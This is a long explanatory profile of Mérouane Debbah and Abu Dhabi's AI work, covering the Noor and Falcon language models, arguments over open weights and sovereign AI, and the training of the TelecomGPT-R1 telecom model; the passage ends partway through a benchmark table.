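# Mérouane Debbah on open-source Falcon models and sovereign AI in the Gulf

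## Debbah's path from radio networks to language models, up to 2022

Mérouane Debbah is an Algerian-French researcher in telecommunications and artificial intelligence. From 2021 to 2023 he was chief researcher at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi. In those years TII built Noor, a language model for Arabic, and Falcon, a family of general models that anyone could download. He is now a professor at Khalifa University, also in Abu Dhabi, where he directs the Digital Future Institute. He argues publicly that a country should keep control of the AI it relies on, an aim known as sovereign AI. Published profiles often fail to separate his own work from that of the institutions around him, and some get the dates wrong.

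### From radio to Abu Dhabi

Debbah has a doctorate in electrical engineering from the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay, and for two decades he worked mainly on radio. According to Khalifa University, he was at Motorola Labs near Paris from 1999 to 2002, at a telecommunications research centre in Vienna until 2003, and at Institut Eurecom on the French Riviera until 2007. He then became a full professor at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school outside Paris, where he directed a research chair named after the equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent. In 2014 he joined the Chinese telecoms company Huawei as vice-president of its French research centre. He stayed until 2021 and directed two of its mathematics laboratories.

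His speciality is random matrix theory, the study of large tables of numbers whose entries vary by chance. Radio engineers need it because signals from a mast with many antennas to a receiver with several travel along many paths. The strengths of those paths form a matrix H, whose entries change unpredictably as signals bounce off walls and cars. The highest data rate the link can carry is the sum of log₂(1 + ρλ/n) over the eigenvalues λ of H multiplied by its conjugate transpose, where ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio and n the number of transmitting antennas. As the matrix grows, the distribution of these eigenvalues settles into a fixed curve, and an engineer can predict the rate from the curve alone.

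The laboratory he joined in 2021 was about a year old. In 2020 the ruler of Abu Dhabi issued a law creating the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), whose applied research arm is TII. The Government of Abu Dhabi's text of the law gives the council "an independent corporate personality" and attaches it to the Executive Council, the emirate's governing cabinet. This independence is only legal, since the government funds TII and controls who oversees it. According to EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020), the chairman of the Executive Council appoints ATRC's board, and the first secretary general, Al Bannai, was then chief executive of EDGE, a state-owned defence group. ATRC has two other arms, ASPIRE, which sets research challenges, and VentureOne, which turns results into companies. In its current profile for the STS forum, a science and technology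 conference, ATRC declares that "capability is sovereignty". According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, a separate body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is now responsible for the emirate's AI policy.

AI was not among TII's founding subjects. Digital Watch's *Abu Dhabi unveils pioneering global centre for advanced technology research* lists seven, from quantum research to directed energy, and the closest to Debbah's field is digital security. In an October 2025 interview on the Convo AI World Podcast, Debbah recalled that he joined as a chief researcher to build an AI centre. His titles fit that account. Technology Innovation Institute's *TII Becomes Board Member of Prestigious Wireless World Research Forum* (2021) lists him as chief researcher for "AI & Telecoms Systems" and acting chief researcher of the digital security centre.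 By April 2022 he was chief researcher of the Digital Science Research Center and of the AI Cross-Center Unit, whose director was Ebtesam Almazrouei. Some profiles call him the founder of the AI centre, but TII's own biography, *Prof. Mérouane Debbah*, uses only the title "Chief Researcher".

### What a language model is

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write and reason in language. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Noor had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and could take up to 2,048 tokens of text as input. From the input, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers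 to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

Those internal numbers are the parameters, and their values after training are the weights. In practice, the weights are the model, and they fit in a file. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022), whose five authors include Debbah, gives the size of a 13-billion-parameter Noor as 26 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. It also uses a standard rule that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for N parameters and D tokens. For 13 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, that comes to roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations, or 33,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. A cluster of 160 such chips would need between eight and nine days.

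How open a model is depends on what its developer releases. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send text through a website or an API, which lets other programs query the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the data and code are public. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its weights, code and information about its data, under a licence that allows any use. Falcon's makers have used the term more loosely. The weights alone give a government worried about foreign suppliers a good deal of protection, because nobody abroad can switch off a copy on a local machine. But the weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on, and nobody can rebuild the model without that data.

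### Noor

Debbah's centre began its language-model work with a French partner. Technology Innovation Institute's *TII, LightOn Partner to Build NOOR Platform for Exascale Computing* (2021), dated 23 December, reports a memorandum of understanding with LightOn, a Paris company experienced in training large models. The platform's first product was to be an Arabic model. Debbah said he wanted the platform, among other things, to "build credibility for Abu Dhabi as a center of AI excellence". The Technology Innovation Institute (2022) announced the finished model, with 10 billion parameters, on 13 April.

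Debbah later said on the podcast that his team was the first to release a large Arabic model, at the end of 2021. TII's two announcements rule out that date. Whether Noor was first depends on what counts as large, because the paper he co-authored describes AraGPT, an earlier Arabic generative model, as the state of the art that Noor was meant to extend.

The project was small by the standards of the field. Lakim and colleagues report that six full-time scientists worked on it for six months, half of them in France and half in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with three rounds of flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi for workshops. *Abu Dhabi unveils world's biggest Arabic AI language processing model* (Warner, 2022) names Almazrouei as the project's leader, while a 2026 notice from Khalifa University credits Debbah with "leading the development of NOOR". Most likely, he headed the research centre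 and she ran the project inside it. He spoke for the project in the launch statement and presented it at a conference that spring.

His slides for that talk, *Energy Bill of Extreme-scale language models* (Debbah, Lakim and colleagues, 2022), and the paper together show how the team made its training text. It took 21 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and added news, government documents, books, poetry and technical writing. Software removed duplicate passages, sorted the pages by language, and then scored each document with a small model trained on Wikipedia, treating text that this model predicted badly as low quality. The team also stripped out the diacritics, the small marks that show Arabic vowels, and replaced four variants of the letter alef with the plain one. This makes prediction easier, but it left Noor with no diacritics to learn from, a drawback for a model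 meant to handle poetry, where the marks often settle how a line reads.

The result was 150 billion tokens, well short of the 260 billion or so that a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives for a 13-billion-parameter model. The rule is drawn from a DeepMind finding, new when Debbah presented it in the talk, that most large models had been trained on too little text for their size. Much of Noor's text may also have been repetition. *AlGhafa Evaluation Benchmark for Arabic Language Models* (Almazrouei, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2023), a later TII paper that Debbah did not co-author, describes a dataset built from 94 Common Crawl snapshots, more than four times as many as Noor used. The AlGhafa team removed duplicates far more strictly and ended up with 64.5 billion tokens. The two projects cut words into tokens differently, so the counts don't compare exactly, but so wide a gap is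 hard to explain by tokenization alone. To train a 14-billion-parameter model, the AlGhafa team had to go through the same text four times.

The claim that Noor was the "largest Arabic model" referred to its parameter count. At 10 billion parameters, Noor was nearly seven times the size of the largest AraGPT model, which had about 1.5 billion, and the claim was sound in April 2022 for models built specifically for Arabic. Sources differ on Noor's size and the number of chips. Debbah's slides attach the claim to a 13-billion-parameter Noor, and the paper, published a month after the launch, describes models of 1.5, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters but none of 10 billion. The launch statement mentions 128 A100 chips, while the slides list 160. Noor's lead was short. Later in 2022 another team described Jasmine, a 13-billion-parameter Arabic model that was still in training, and by the end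 of 2023 Jais, a bilingual model of the same size, had been released. In a 2026 notice, Khalifa University calls Noor only "one of the largest" at launch, but its staff page, *Merouane Debbah*, keeps the stronger wording.

Size is a poor guide to quality, and the 2022 paper measured electricity use and carbon emissions rather than skill in Arabic. The best comparison came from the AlGhafa team, who tested Noor on Arabic multiple-choice questions, where both Jais and the team's own new model scored higher. They also asked three Arabic speakers to label 20 sentences from each of several models without knowing which model had written them. The raters judged 60% of Noor's sentences confusing, against 90% of AraGPT's and 65% of Jais's. The gap between Noor and Jais is only one sentence out of 20. The gap between Noor and AraGPT is more convincing, and it suggests that Noor's larger size made its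 writing somewhat more coherent.

Noor was not an open model in any of the senses above, and TII began releasing downloadable weights only with Falcon. Almazrouei told Warner that companies and academics would build tools on Noor and that TII would release a smaller version as open source. In late 2023 her colleagues were still testing the 10-billion-parameter model through an API, and their comparison included no smaller version.

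Lakim and colleagues put the whole project's emissions at 36.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a little under two years of an average American's emissions, which they put at 20 tonnes a year. Training accounted for 65% of the total. The team trained the smallest model on a supercomputer in Luxembourg, where a kilowatt-hour produced 60 grams of carbon dioxide, and the three larger ones on TII's own cluster in the UAE, where it produced 600. Running every computation in France would have cut the total to 14.9 tonnes. The paper doesn't dwell on the connection to sovereignty, but training the larger models at home in 2022 gave TII control of the machines and also produced most of the project's emissions.

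### The argument for regional models

On the podcast in 2025, Debbah argued that a model for Arabic speakers should be trained on text and images from their own culture. He granted that a user can translate an Arabic request into English, give it to ChatGPT and translate the answer back into good Arabic, but said the result is "an English guy speaking in Arabic". For example, a report will mention Mark Twain, who means nothing in particular to an Arab reader, and a request for a picture of a wedding will probably produce one with a church in it.

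That material is scarce, he said, because most of the web is in English. He attributed this to history and to the cost of an internet connection, which people need to upload anything and which is expensive in many African countries. Speech is scarcer than writing because somebody has to record it first. Dialects are the hardest to cover because there are so many of them and so little data for each. Noor had not addressed dialects, as its makers aimed at Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books.

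Common Crawl data support Debbah's point about the web's imbalance. Almazrouei and colleagues report that English makes up about 46% of recent Common Crawl snapshots and Arabic between 0.5% and 0.7%, although Arabic is the native language of some 360 million people. They suspect that the crawler may also miss Arabic sites.

Debbah gave the Twain and wedding examples as illustrations, without test results, but independent work describes a similar problem. *Beyond translation*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a chatbot that receives a question in Greek about local traffic rules and replies in fluent Greek with British law. This example involves no translation step, so the round trip Debbah described doesn't explain the error. A model can write a language well and still assume the wrong country. EPFL and its partners built a benchmark, INCLUDE, to measure such failures.

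It is less clear that a separate model for each region would solve the problem. Jais, which came first overall in TII's own tests, had learned from twice as much English as Arabic, and a quarter of its original Arabic dataset was machine-translated from English, the kind of material Debbah warns against. TII's Arabic-only model did better than Jais on reading comprehension, including in dialects. Neither result shows much about cultural knowledge, because the AlGhafa team assembled its benchmark from existing datasets, some of them translated, and a model can answer most such questions without knowing what an Arab wedding looks like.

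Debbah no longer recommends building Arabic foundation models from scratch, as his centre did in 2022. He said on the podcast that because dialect data is so scarce, developers should take an existing general-purpose base model and train it further on the regional material they have. TII has since adopted this approach. *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, describes TII's Falcon-Arabic as an extension of the general Falcon 3 model, with 32,000 extra Arabic tokens in the vocabulary and training text written by Arabic speakers in both dialect and standard Arabic.

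## Falcon and the case for open weights, 2023 to 2024

TII had offered Noor only through an API, but in May 2023 it published the weights of Falcon-40B, named for its 40 billion parameters. Its engineers had begun writing the training software for Falcon in August 2022, four months after Noor's launch, and started training that December. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) describes Falcon-40B, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, and Falcon-180B, which TII released in September 2023.

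### How TII built the models

The team relied mainly on web text. It started from Common Crawl, as Noor's makers had, and cleaned it in three steps. Software first dropped pages from known adult sites, extracted the readable text and kept the pages in English, about 48% of the total. Simple rules then removed repetitive text, documents of odd length and leftovers such as navigation buttons, which brought the share down to 23%. Finally, one program discarded near-identical documents and another cut passages that appeared word for word elsewhere. About 12% remained, some 5 trillion tokens, which the team named RefinedWeb. Noor's makers had used a trained model to judge pages, but the Falcon team avoided this, except to identify languages, because such filters can introduce biases.

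Most developers at the time thought that a good model needed plenty of books, papers and other hand-picked sources as well as web text. To test this, the team trained small models of identical design on different collections. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained on RefinedWeb averaged 59.8% on a set of language tests, against 57.9% for one trained on The Pile, a popular hand-picked collection, and 57.4% for one trained on the team's own web text before filtering. A model trained on C4, an older web collection, scored 59.6%, too close to the RefinedWeb result to show a difference. But C4 was too small for Falcon, so RefinedWeb's main advantage was that it supplied much more text of that quality. The tests covered only ordinary language, and the team expected a model trained on web text alone to do badly on code.

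In the final mixture, 76% of the tokens came from English web pages and 8% from pages in other European languages. The rest came from books, online conversations, code and technical writing. Arabic had no share of its own, and the team warned that the models were unlikely to work well beyond English and European languages in the Latin alphabet. Falcon, the Gulf's best-known language model, was therefore the kind of English-centred system that Debbah later criticised when he argued for regional models.

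| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations | A100 chips | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²² | 384 | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 1 trillion | 25 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 384 | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-180B | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | up to 4,096 | TII's own |

The largest model was trained on almost exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the rule that Noor had missed. The smallest was trained on far more tokens per parameter, which takes more compute but produces a better model that is still small enough to run on a laptop.

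The team also changed the design to save memory. A language model writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier tokens. Many attention heads work in parallel. Each computes a list of numbers called a "query" from the new token and compares it with a "key" for each earlier token. The closer the match, the more that earlier token's "value", another list of numbers, contributes to the result. Software stores the keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The size of the cache in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

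Falcon-180B has 80 layers, each with 232 query heads that share eight sets of keys and values. With 64 numbers per head, giving every query head its own keys and values would require a cache of 2 × 80 × 232 × 64 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 10 gigabytes, for a text of 2,048 tokens. Sharing shrinks the cache 29-fold to 335 megabytes. The team chose eight sets because it split each layer across eight chips, so each chip could hold one set. In a trial with 3-billion-parameter models, the shared design scored 54.6% and the standard one 54.4%, a difference well within the noise. A smaller cache lets one server handle more conversations at once, but it doesn't shrink the weights, which take up 360 gigabytes. Anyone could download Falcon-180B, but running it typically took eight A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

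TII rented its training chips from Amazon's cloud, so the project relied on a foreign supplier. The connections between the chips were slow, at 50 gigabits per second per chip compared with 200 in the best clusters, so the team wrote its own software to divide the work. It split the model's 80 layers into eight blocks of ten and spread each layer over eight chips, so one copy of the model occupied 64 chips. Sixty-four copies trained in parallel on different text, using 4,096 chips in total.

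The largest run took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule (6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens), more than 300 times the estimate for the 13-billion-parameter Noor. Almazrouei and colleagues report 43,500 petaflop-days, which is the same amount. In *TelecomGPT*, a set of slides for a July 2024 talk at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), Debbah put the run at about 7 million chip-hours. That works out to 71 days on the full cluster, with each chip doing about 150 trillion operations a second. This is a little under half of each chip's rated maximum, a respectable rate for a cluster with slow connections.

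### What the compute bought

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Falcon-180B scored 70.6%. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 70.0%, and GPT-4 scored 86.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, Falcon scored 89.0%, between GPT-3.5's 85.5% and GPT-4's 95.3%. Falcon, whose training text was only 3% code, did worse than GPT-3.5 at programming, solving 35.4% of the problems in the HumanEval test compared with 48.1%.

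The team called Falcon-180B one of the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large, but its tests don't establish that ranking. The claim rests largely on an average over about twenty language tasks, where Falcon scored 77.1% and PaLM-2 Large 77.5%. On one of them, ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, PaLM-2 Large led by about 8 to 13 points depending on the round. The comparisons also left out Anthropic's Claude. Scores on such tests also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. When the team listed the answer options in the question, Falcon-180B's score on a set of hard science questions rose from 63.7% to 83.5%.

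Falcon-180B's claim to be the best open model was sounder. Its main rival, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, scored 68.9% on MMLU and 30.5% on HumanEval. Falcon-180B beat it on almost every test the two had in common, but the margins were small for a model that took about four and a half times as much computation to train and cost far more to run.

Falcon was well known before the 180B model appeared. Victor and Efrati, in *Rise of New Open-Source AI Model Sparks Startup Acquisition Talks*, described it as one of the most promising challengers to the closed models of OpenAI and Google. An undated slide deck from Debbah's time as chief researcher makes the narrower claim that Falcon-40B beat GPT-3 with 75% of the training compute. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens imply 3.2 × 10²³ operations, compared with 2.4 × 10²³ for Falcon-40B, which supports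 the 75% figure.

### Who did the work

A speaker biography on the Aristotle Forum's website credits Debbah with "a leading role" in Noor and Falcon, and other profiles say he led the work. Press accounts often name Hakim Hacid instead. The paper by Almazrouei and colleagues is the best evidence because it lists fourteen authors alphabetically and then describes what each did.

Debbah appears once in the list, under "Leadership", with Julien Launay and Ebtesam Almazrouei, and is not credited with work on the data, the architecture or the training runs. Launay also worked on pretraining, the experiments with data and design, and evaluation, and both he and Almazrouei helped write the paper. Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow built the training software. Guilherme Penedo is listed first for web data and is the first author of the separate paper on RefinedWeb, which Debbah did not co-author.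 "A leading role" is therefore accurate if it means that Debbah was one of three people in charge.

Hacid is neither an author nor a listed contributor. He became a spokesman for later versions. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), an Arabic news report on TII's newest models, gives his title as chief researcher of TII's AI and digital science centre. Debbah had moved to Khalifa University by then. He still held the title of senior AI adviser at TII in mid-2024, but the title is weak evidence for crediting him with anything after the 2023 models.

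### The licence

TII first licensed Falcon-40B for commercial use with a 10% fee on larger commercial uses. According to Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*, TII waived the royalties in the summer of 2023. It moved the 7B and 40B models to Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work without payment.

TII wrote its own licence for Falcon-180B, with restrictions meant to ensure responsible use. The licence therefore does not meet the strict definition of open source, although the team kept calling the model open source. Falcon-40B came closer to the definition because its licence qualified, and the team described the data in detail and published 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, about an eighth of the English total. It lacked only the training code, which the team described at length but did not include in its list of releases.

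TII has kept its own licence terms for later Falcon models. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index last updated in September 2025, assesses the openness of each part of Falcon-H1-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model that TII released in May 2025. The weights of both the base and instruction-tuned versions are free to download, and TII has documented the hardware and the instruction data. The index's editors found no training code and only a small sample of the training data, and they marked the Falcon licence as "not an open license". Their entry on data cites 2023 documentation of RefinedWeb, so it is a weak guide to what went into the 2025 model. Their verdicts on code and licence don't depend on that documentation, and they make Falcon-H1 an open-weight model rather than an open-source one.

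### The case for giving weights away

Debbah's own argument for open weights is hard to find in what he presented at the time. In the abstract for a May talk, *Large Language Models*, Debbah (2024) promised to cover the "challenges and opportunities" of open-source models. INSEAD's *Open Source AI, Ecosystems & National Adaptation* (2024) used similar terms to advertise a 6 June session with Debbah and Reda Nidhakou, the acting head of ATRC's venture arm, but that wording is the business school's. Debbah's ITU slides a month later describe Falcon-180B as "The World's Most Powerful Open Access Large Language Model" and give its size, compute and top leaderboard ranking, but make no case for openness. Much of their text comes from the abstract of the 2023 paper.

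One slide in Debbah's earlier deck, *The Super Power of (Open Source) Large Language Models*, shows a few large companies supplying the models on which hundreds of start-ups depend. Another says that an organisation can run a model on its own premises and should think about privacy, since the model may handle sensitive information. Together these points suggest an argument for weights that a customer can hold, but Debbah did not state it.

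In the 2023 paper, Almazrouei and colleagues argued for openness on the grounds that the free exchange of ideas speeds up technical and economic progress, and that a wider community working on open models can make them safer and more reliable. Debbah is a co-author, though he is not among the five people credited with writing the paper.

Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, made the political case for open weights. In TII's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation'* (2024), he spoke of steering AI "towards greater transparency and accessibility". By October 2026 he had changed his emphasis. According to Al Bayan, he said that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities. That argument supports building models in the UAE whether or not TII releases the weights.

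Hacid's argument is more practical. He told Al Bayan that TII's new models let developers and researchers across the region build applications around Emirati dialect and culture. In a TII release of November 2024, republished by The Brand Berries, he defended open source as the right course but acknowledged that it is hard. The National (2024) reported that a speaker at the open-source summit announced in that release said "it takes some explaining" to show customers the benefit of open models.

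Middle East AI News pointed out that the benefit for customers is mostly control, because a government that has downloaded the weights does not need to send its data to OpenAI's servers. This is the strongest part of the case for open weights, and it holds even if nothing else is released. The claims about transparency and shared safety research depend on more than the weights, because outsiders often need the training data to understand why a model behaves as it does, and TII published only part of that data.

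### Who pays for a free model

A developer that gives its weights away needs a continuing source of money elsewhere. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the 7 million chip-hours for Falcon-180B would have cost $14 million, not counting salaries, failed runs and data processing. The model lost its lead a few months later. Middle East AI News observed in February 2024 that top rankings "come and go" and that staying near the top takes long-term investment. Meta could pay for Llama from its advertising business. TII had dropped the 10% fee and relied on the government of Abu Dhabi and on AI71, a company ATRC had launched in November 2023 to sell services built on Falcon.

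TII announced the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit body for open-source generative AI, on 13 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. As a founding member, TII pledged $300 million for the foundation's projects. The foundation would help adapt Falcon to particular industries, provide computing for research and bring outside contributors into its decisions. It was modelled on the Linux Foundation, which supports the free Linux operating system on behalf of the many companies that use it. During the summit, the governments of Serbia and of São Paulo state in Brazil signed memoranda of understanding on Falcon.

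The foundation has left little trace since. TII still mentioned it in the November 2024 release, but Al Bayan's account of the October 2026 launch does not, and TII does not appear to have published a list of funded projects or a figure for how much of the $300 million it spent. The comparison with Linux was always weak. Thousands of programmers can each improve a small part of an operating system, and the improvements add up. Someone who retrains Falcon for a private purpose produces a separate model, and the next version still depends on whoever pays for the next large training run. In that respect Falcon was closer to a state research programme with free products. Neither the foundation nor the licence changed its source of funding, so it can last for as long as the state wants it.

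### Weights that nobody can recall

The other main objection concerns misuse. A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this, because copies remain on other people's machines. A licence that forbids harmful uses gives the developer grounds to sue, but it won't stop a criminal. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also a weak barrier, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

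Falcon's makers left most of this to their users. The 2023 paper recommends "adequate guardrails" and tests for bias and harm before anyone uses the models, and describes the chat versions as light demonstrations. That was defensible at the time, because a model that solved about a third of HumanEval's short programming exercises was little help to an attacker. Open-weight models have since become far more capable, and the same argument would not hold for the strongest of them.

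Before release, a developer can also remove dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, from the training data. This is a better safeguard for open weights than teaching refusals, because a user can't recover knowledge that the model never acquired. But hacking also depends on general programming and reasoning ability, which no developer would want to remove. A determined user could also collect the missing material and train the model on it. Filtering can make misuse harder but can't rule it out, so it doesn't answer the objection.

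This argument has less force against Falcon, whose recent models are small. Users also don't need the most capable model available to get the benefits of control that TII advertises. For example, a ministry that wants to summarise Arabic documents on its own servers doesn't need a model that is good at hacking.

### Falcon among open-weight models in 2026

TII has chosen to have Falcon compete on efficiency rather than for first place. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* describes a 7-billion-parameter model from January 2026 that scored 88.1% on AIME-24, a mathematics competition, and beat some larger systems from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia. Aigazine reports that it scored 16 on the broader Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. That put it ahead of a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model but behind Alibaba's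 Qwen3 VL 8B, which is about the same size.

Abu Dhabi has a more open model family than Falcon. In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Horizon, a set of six models. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reports that the institute also published the training data and code. Combs (2026) covered the same release in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*.

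TII's newest models, announced in October 2026, are more specialized: a 1.6-billion-parameter speech-recognition model, a model that reads Arabic text in images, and Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a benchmark of Emirati usage, heritage and poetry, higher than every other open model in the comparison. Al Bayan reports that it will be available through TII's Falcon Chat website but doesn't mention downloadable weights.

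## From general models to telecom models, 2023 to 2026

Debbah left TII for Khalifa University in 2023. He had come to believe that the value of AI lay in its uses in particular sectors and in the networks that would connect AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks as well as to write. Falcon's history fits his view about sectors, since its largest model was expensive to train and soon lost its lead. His interest in networks for agents took him back to telecommunications, his old field.

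Debbah had begun working on telecom models before he left. In *TelecomGPT-R1*, the model card for his team's 2026 telecom model, the team traces the programme to a 2023 paper he co-wrote on generative models as a foundation for self-improving wireless networks.

### Debbah's picture of 6G

Debbah expects 6G to connect AI agents as well as people, and to use semantic communication. That would be a bigger change than faster data, which is mostly what each new generation of mobile networks has brought. The press describes 6G mainly in terms of speed. *Du and Khalifa University 6G trials bolster UAE role* (Combs, 2026) reported on trials by the university and du, an Emirati operator, and gave faster speeds as the benefit for users.

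An ordinary network delivers every bit as sent, whatever the bits mean. In semantic communication, the sender transmits a compact description of the meaning, and a model at the other end rebuilds the content. A photograph of a street might take a megabyte, while the sentence "a red car is turning left" takes 25 bytes. The receiver gets an image of a red car, but not of that particular car. That may be enough for a vehicle trying to avoid a collision, but not for someone who needs the number plate.

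Debbah also expects phones without apps. A user would tell an agent what they want, and the agent would deal with the airline or the bank. His institute has built a small part of this for network customers. Khalifa University's *Digital Future Institute* page describes a demo where a user asks aloud in Arabic for a very fast network. Software turns the speech into text, a telecom language model extracts the technical request, and a control system sets up a "slice", a share of the network with its own guarantees. The page gives no figures for how often the system misunderstands a request.

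### TelecomGPT and its Arabic version

Debbah's research centre and TII built the first TelecomGPT in mid-2024. They trained an existing general model further on telecom documents, then on examples of instructions and good responses, and finally on which answers to prefer. The resulting model beat GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral on telecom tests, according to Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard*. A second version followed in November 2025, when the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, announced a partnership with Khalifa University on telecom models, data and benchmarks (GSMA, 2025).

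TelecomGPT-Arabic, which the university developed with du, Nokia, Microsoft and the ITU, lets staff handle complaints and troubleshoot devices in Arabic. Khalifa University's *6G Research Center Showcases Telco AI Innovations at MWC25 Doha* (2025) reports that the university showed it in Doha that same month. In July 2026 the newspaper Emarat Al Youm described a model of this kind from the university as supporting decision-makers in daily operations. The institute cites an industry award for TelecomGPT-Arabic but lists no test scores on its page, and an award is weak evidence of accuracy.

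### How the team trained TelecomGPT-R1

TelecomGPT-R1, which went live on 22 June 2026, is the programme's most ambitious language model. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Debbah is listed last of the ten authors, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. The first author, Bohao Wang, is also affiliated with Zhejiang University in China. The team started from Qwen3.5, a family of general models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and did only post-training, using eight Nvidia H200 chips.

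The training questions cover four kinds of work: identifying which group is responsible for a standard, recalling telecom facts, calculating or reading code and tables, and diagnosing faults. The material came from public sources, including the specifications of 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks. Other AI models then wrote step-by-step solutions. This was harder than the team expected. For questions about standards, strong models such as GPT-5.4 produced a valid solution only about half the time, even when given the correct answer, because they confused the responsibilities of different 3GPP groups. The team identified the missing fact behind each failure, added it to the prompt and tried again, until every question had at least one valid solution. As a further check, the team cut off each solution before its conclusion and kept it only if another model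 could finish it correctly.

This produced 92,380 worked examples. In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce them token by token, with the same kind of penalty used to train a language model from scratch. The team kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, a method called LoRA that takes less computation. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 12,500 prompts. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Together the two sets contain 104,880 items. The model card lists 158,915, so it may describe a different version of the data.

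In the second stage, each response is judged relative to the group of responses to the same prompt. Its advantage is (R − mean) / standard deviation, where R is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are the group's. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The team's method, DAPO, discards such groups and samples new ones. But when the program checked only the final answer, nearly all the groups for the fault questions had identical rewards for much of the training.

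### The reward for diagnosing a fault

A fault question gives measurements from a test drive, along with the settings of nearby antennas, and asks why download speeds fell. There are eight possible causes, such as an antenna that points too far down, interference between cells or a car that is moving too fast. The team wrote a fixed procedure that calculates the relevant quantities, compares them with thresholds and names the cause. The reward is

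R = min(1, A + 0.5 × G × D)

A is 1 if the final option is correct, D is 1 if the diagnosis in the working is correct, and G is 1 if the calculations are correct. Otherwise each is 0. For G to be 1, the response must report every quantity that the diagnosis needs, normally to within 5%, and apply every threshold correctly.

Wang and colleagues give two examples in which the right answer was option C1, an antenna tilted too far down. One response did the calculations correctly and diagnosed the tilt but gave C3 as its final answer, so it earned 0.5. The other noticed the phone switching back and forth between cells, guessed C5 without checking any thresholds, and earned 0. In a group with one response like the first and three like the second, the mean reward would be 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.217. The careful response would have an advantage of about +1.7 and each guess about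 −0.6. If only final answers counted, all four would score 0.

However, the reward doesn't distinguish sound working from a lucky guess when both give the correct option. Sound working would bring the total to 1.5, but the total is capped at 1, the same score a lucky guess gets. Working through the problem still scores higher on average, because a blind guess among eight causes is right only one time in eight. But the reward doesn't discourage a shortcut that usually leads to the right option, so a correct answer from the trained model doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

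The partial credit seems to help a lot. In a trial with the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on TeleLogs, the leaderboard's fault test, was 58.0% when only the final answer counted and 87.5% with the full reward. When the team gave credit for the working without checking it, accuracy was 65.2%. The true benefit may be smaller than the gap of almost 30 points, because Wang and colleagues (2026) had earlier reached 75.0% with a model of the same size using a simple right-or-wrong reward, though on different training data.

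### Results on the seven tests

The GSMA Open Telco Leaderboard ranks models on seven telecom tests. The table gives percentage scores from Wang and colleagues' main paper, and the last row leaves out TeleTables.

| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-27B | After worked examples | TelecomGPT-R1-27B | AT&T OTel 8.3B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP-TSG | Match text to a 3GPP group | 45.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 | 81.4 | 70.0 |
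| ORANBench | Open radio network standards | 76.4 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 86.0 |
| srsRANBench | Telecom source code | 79.2 | 84.7 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 84.7 |
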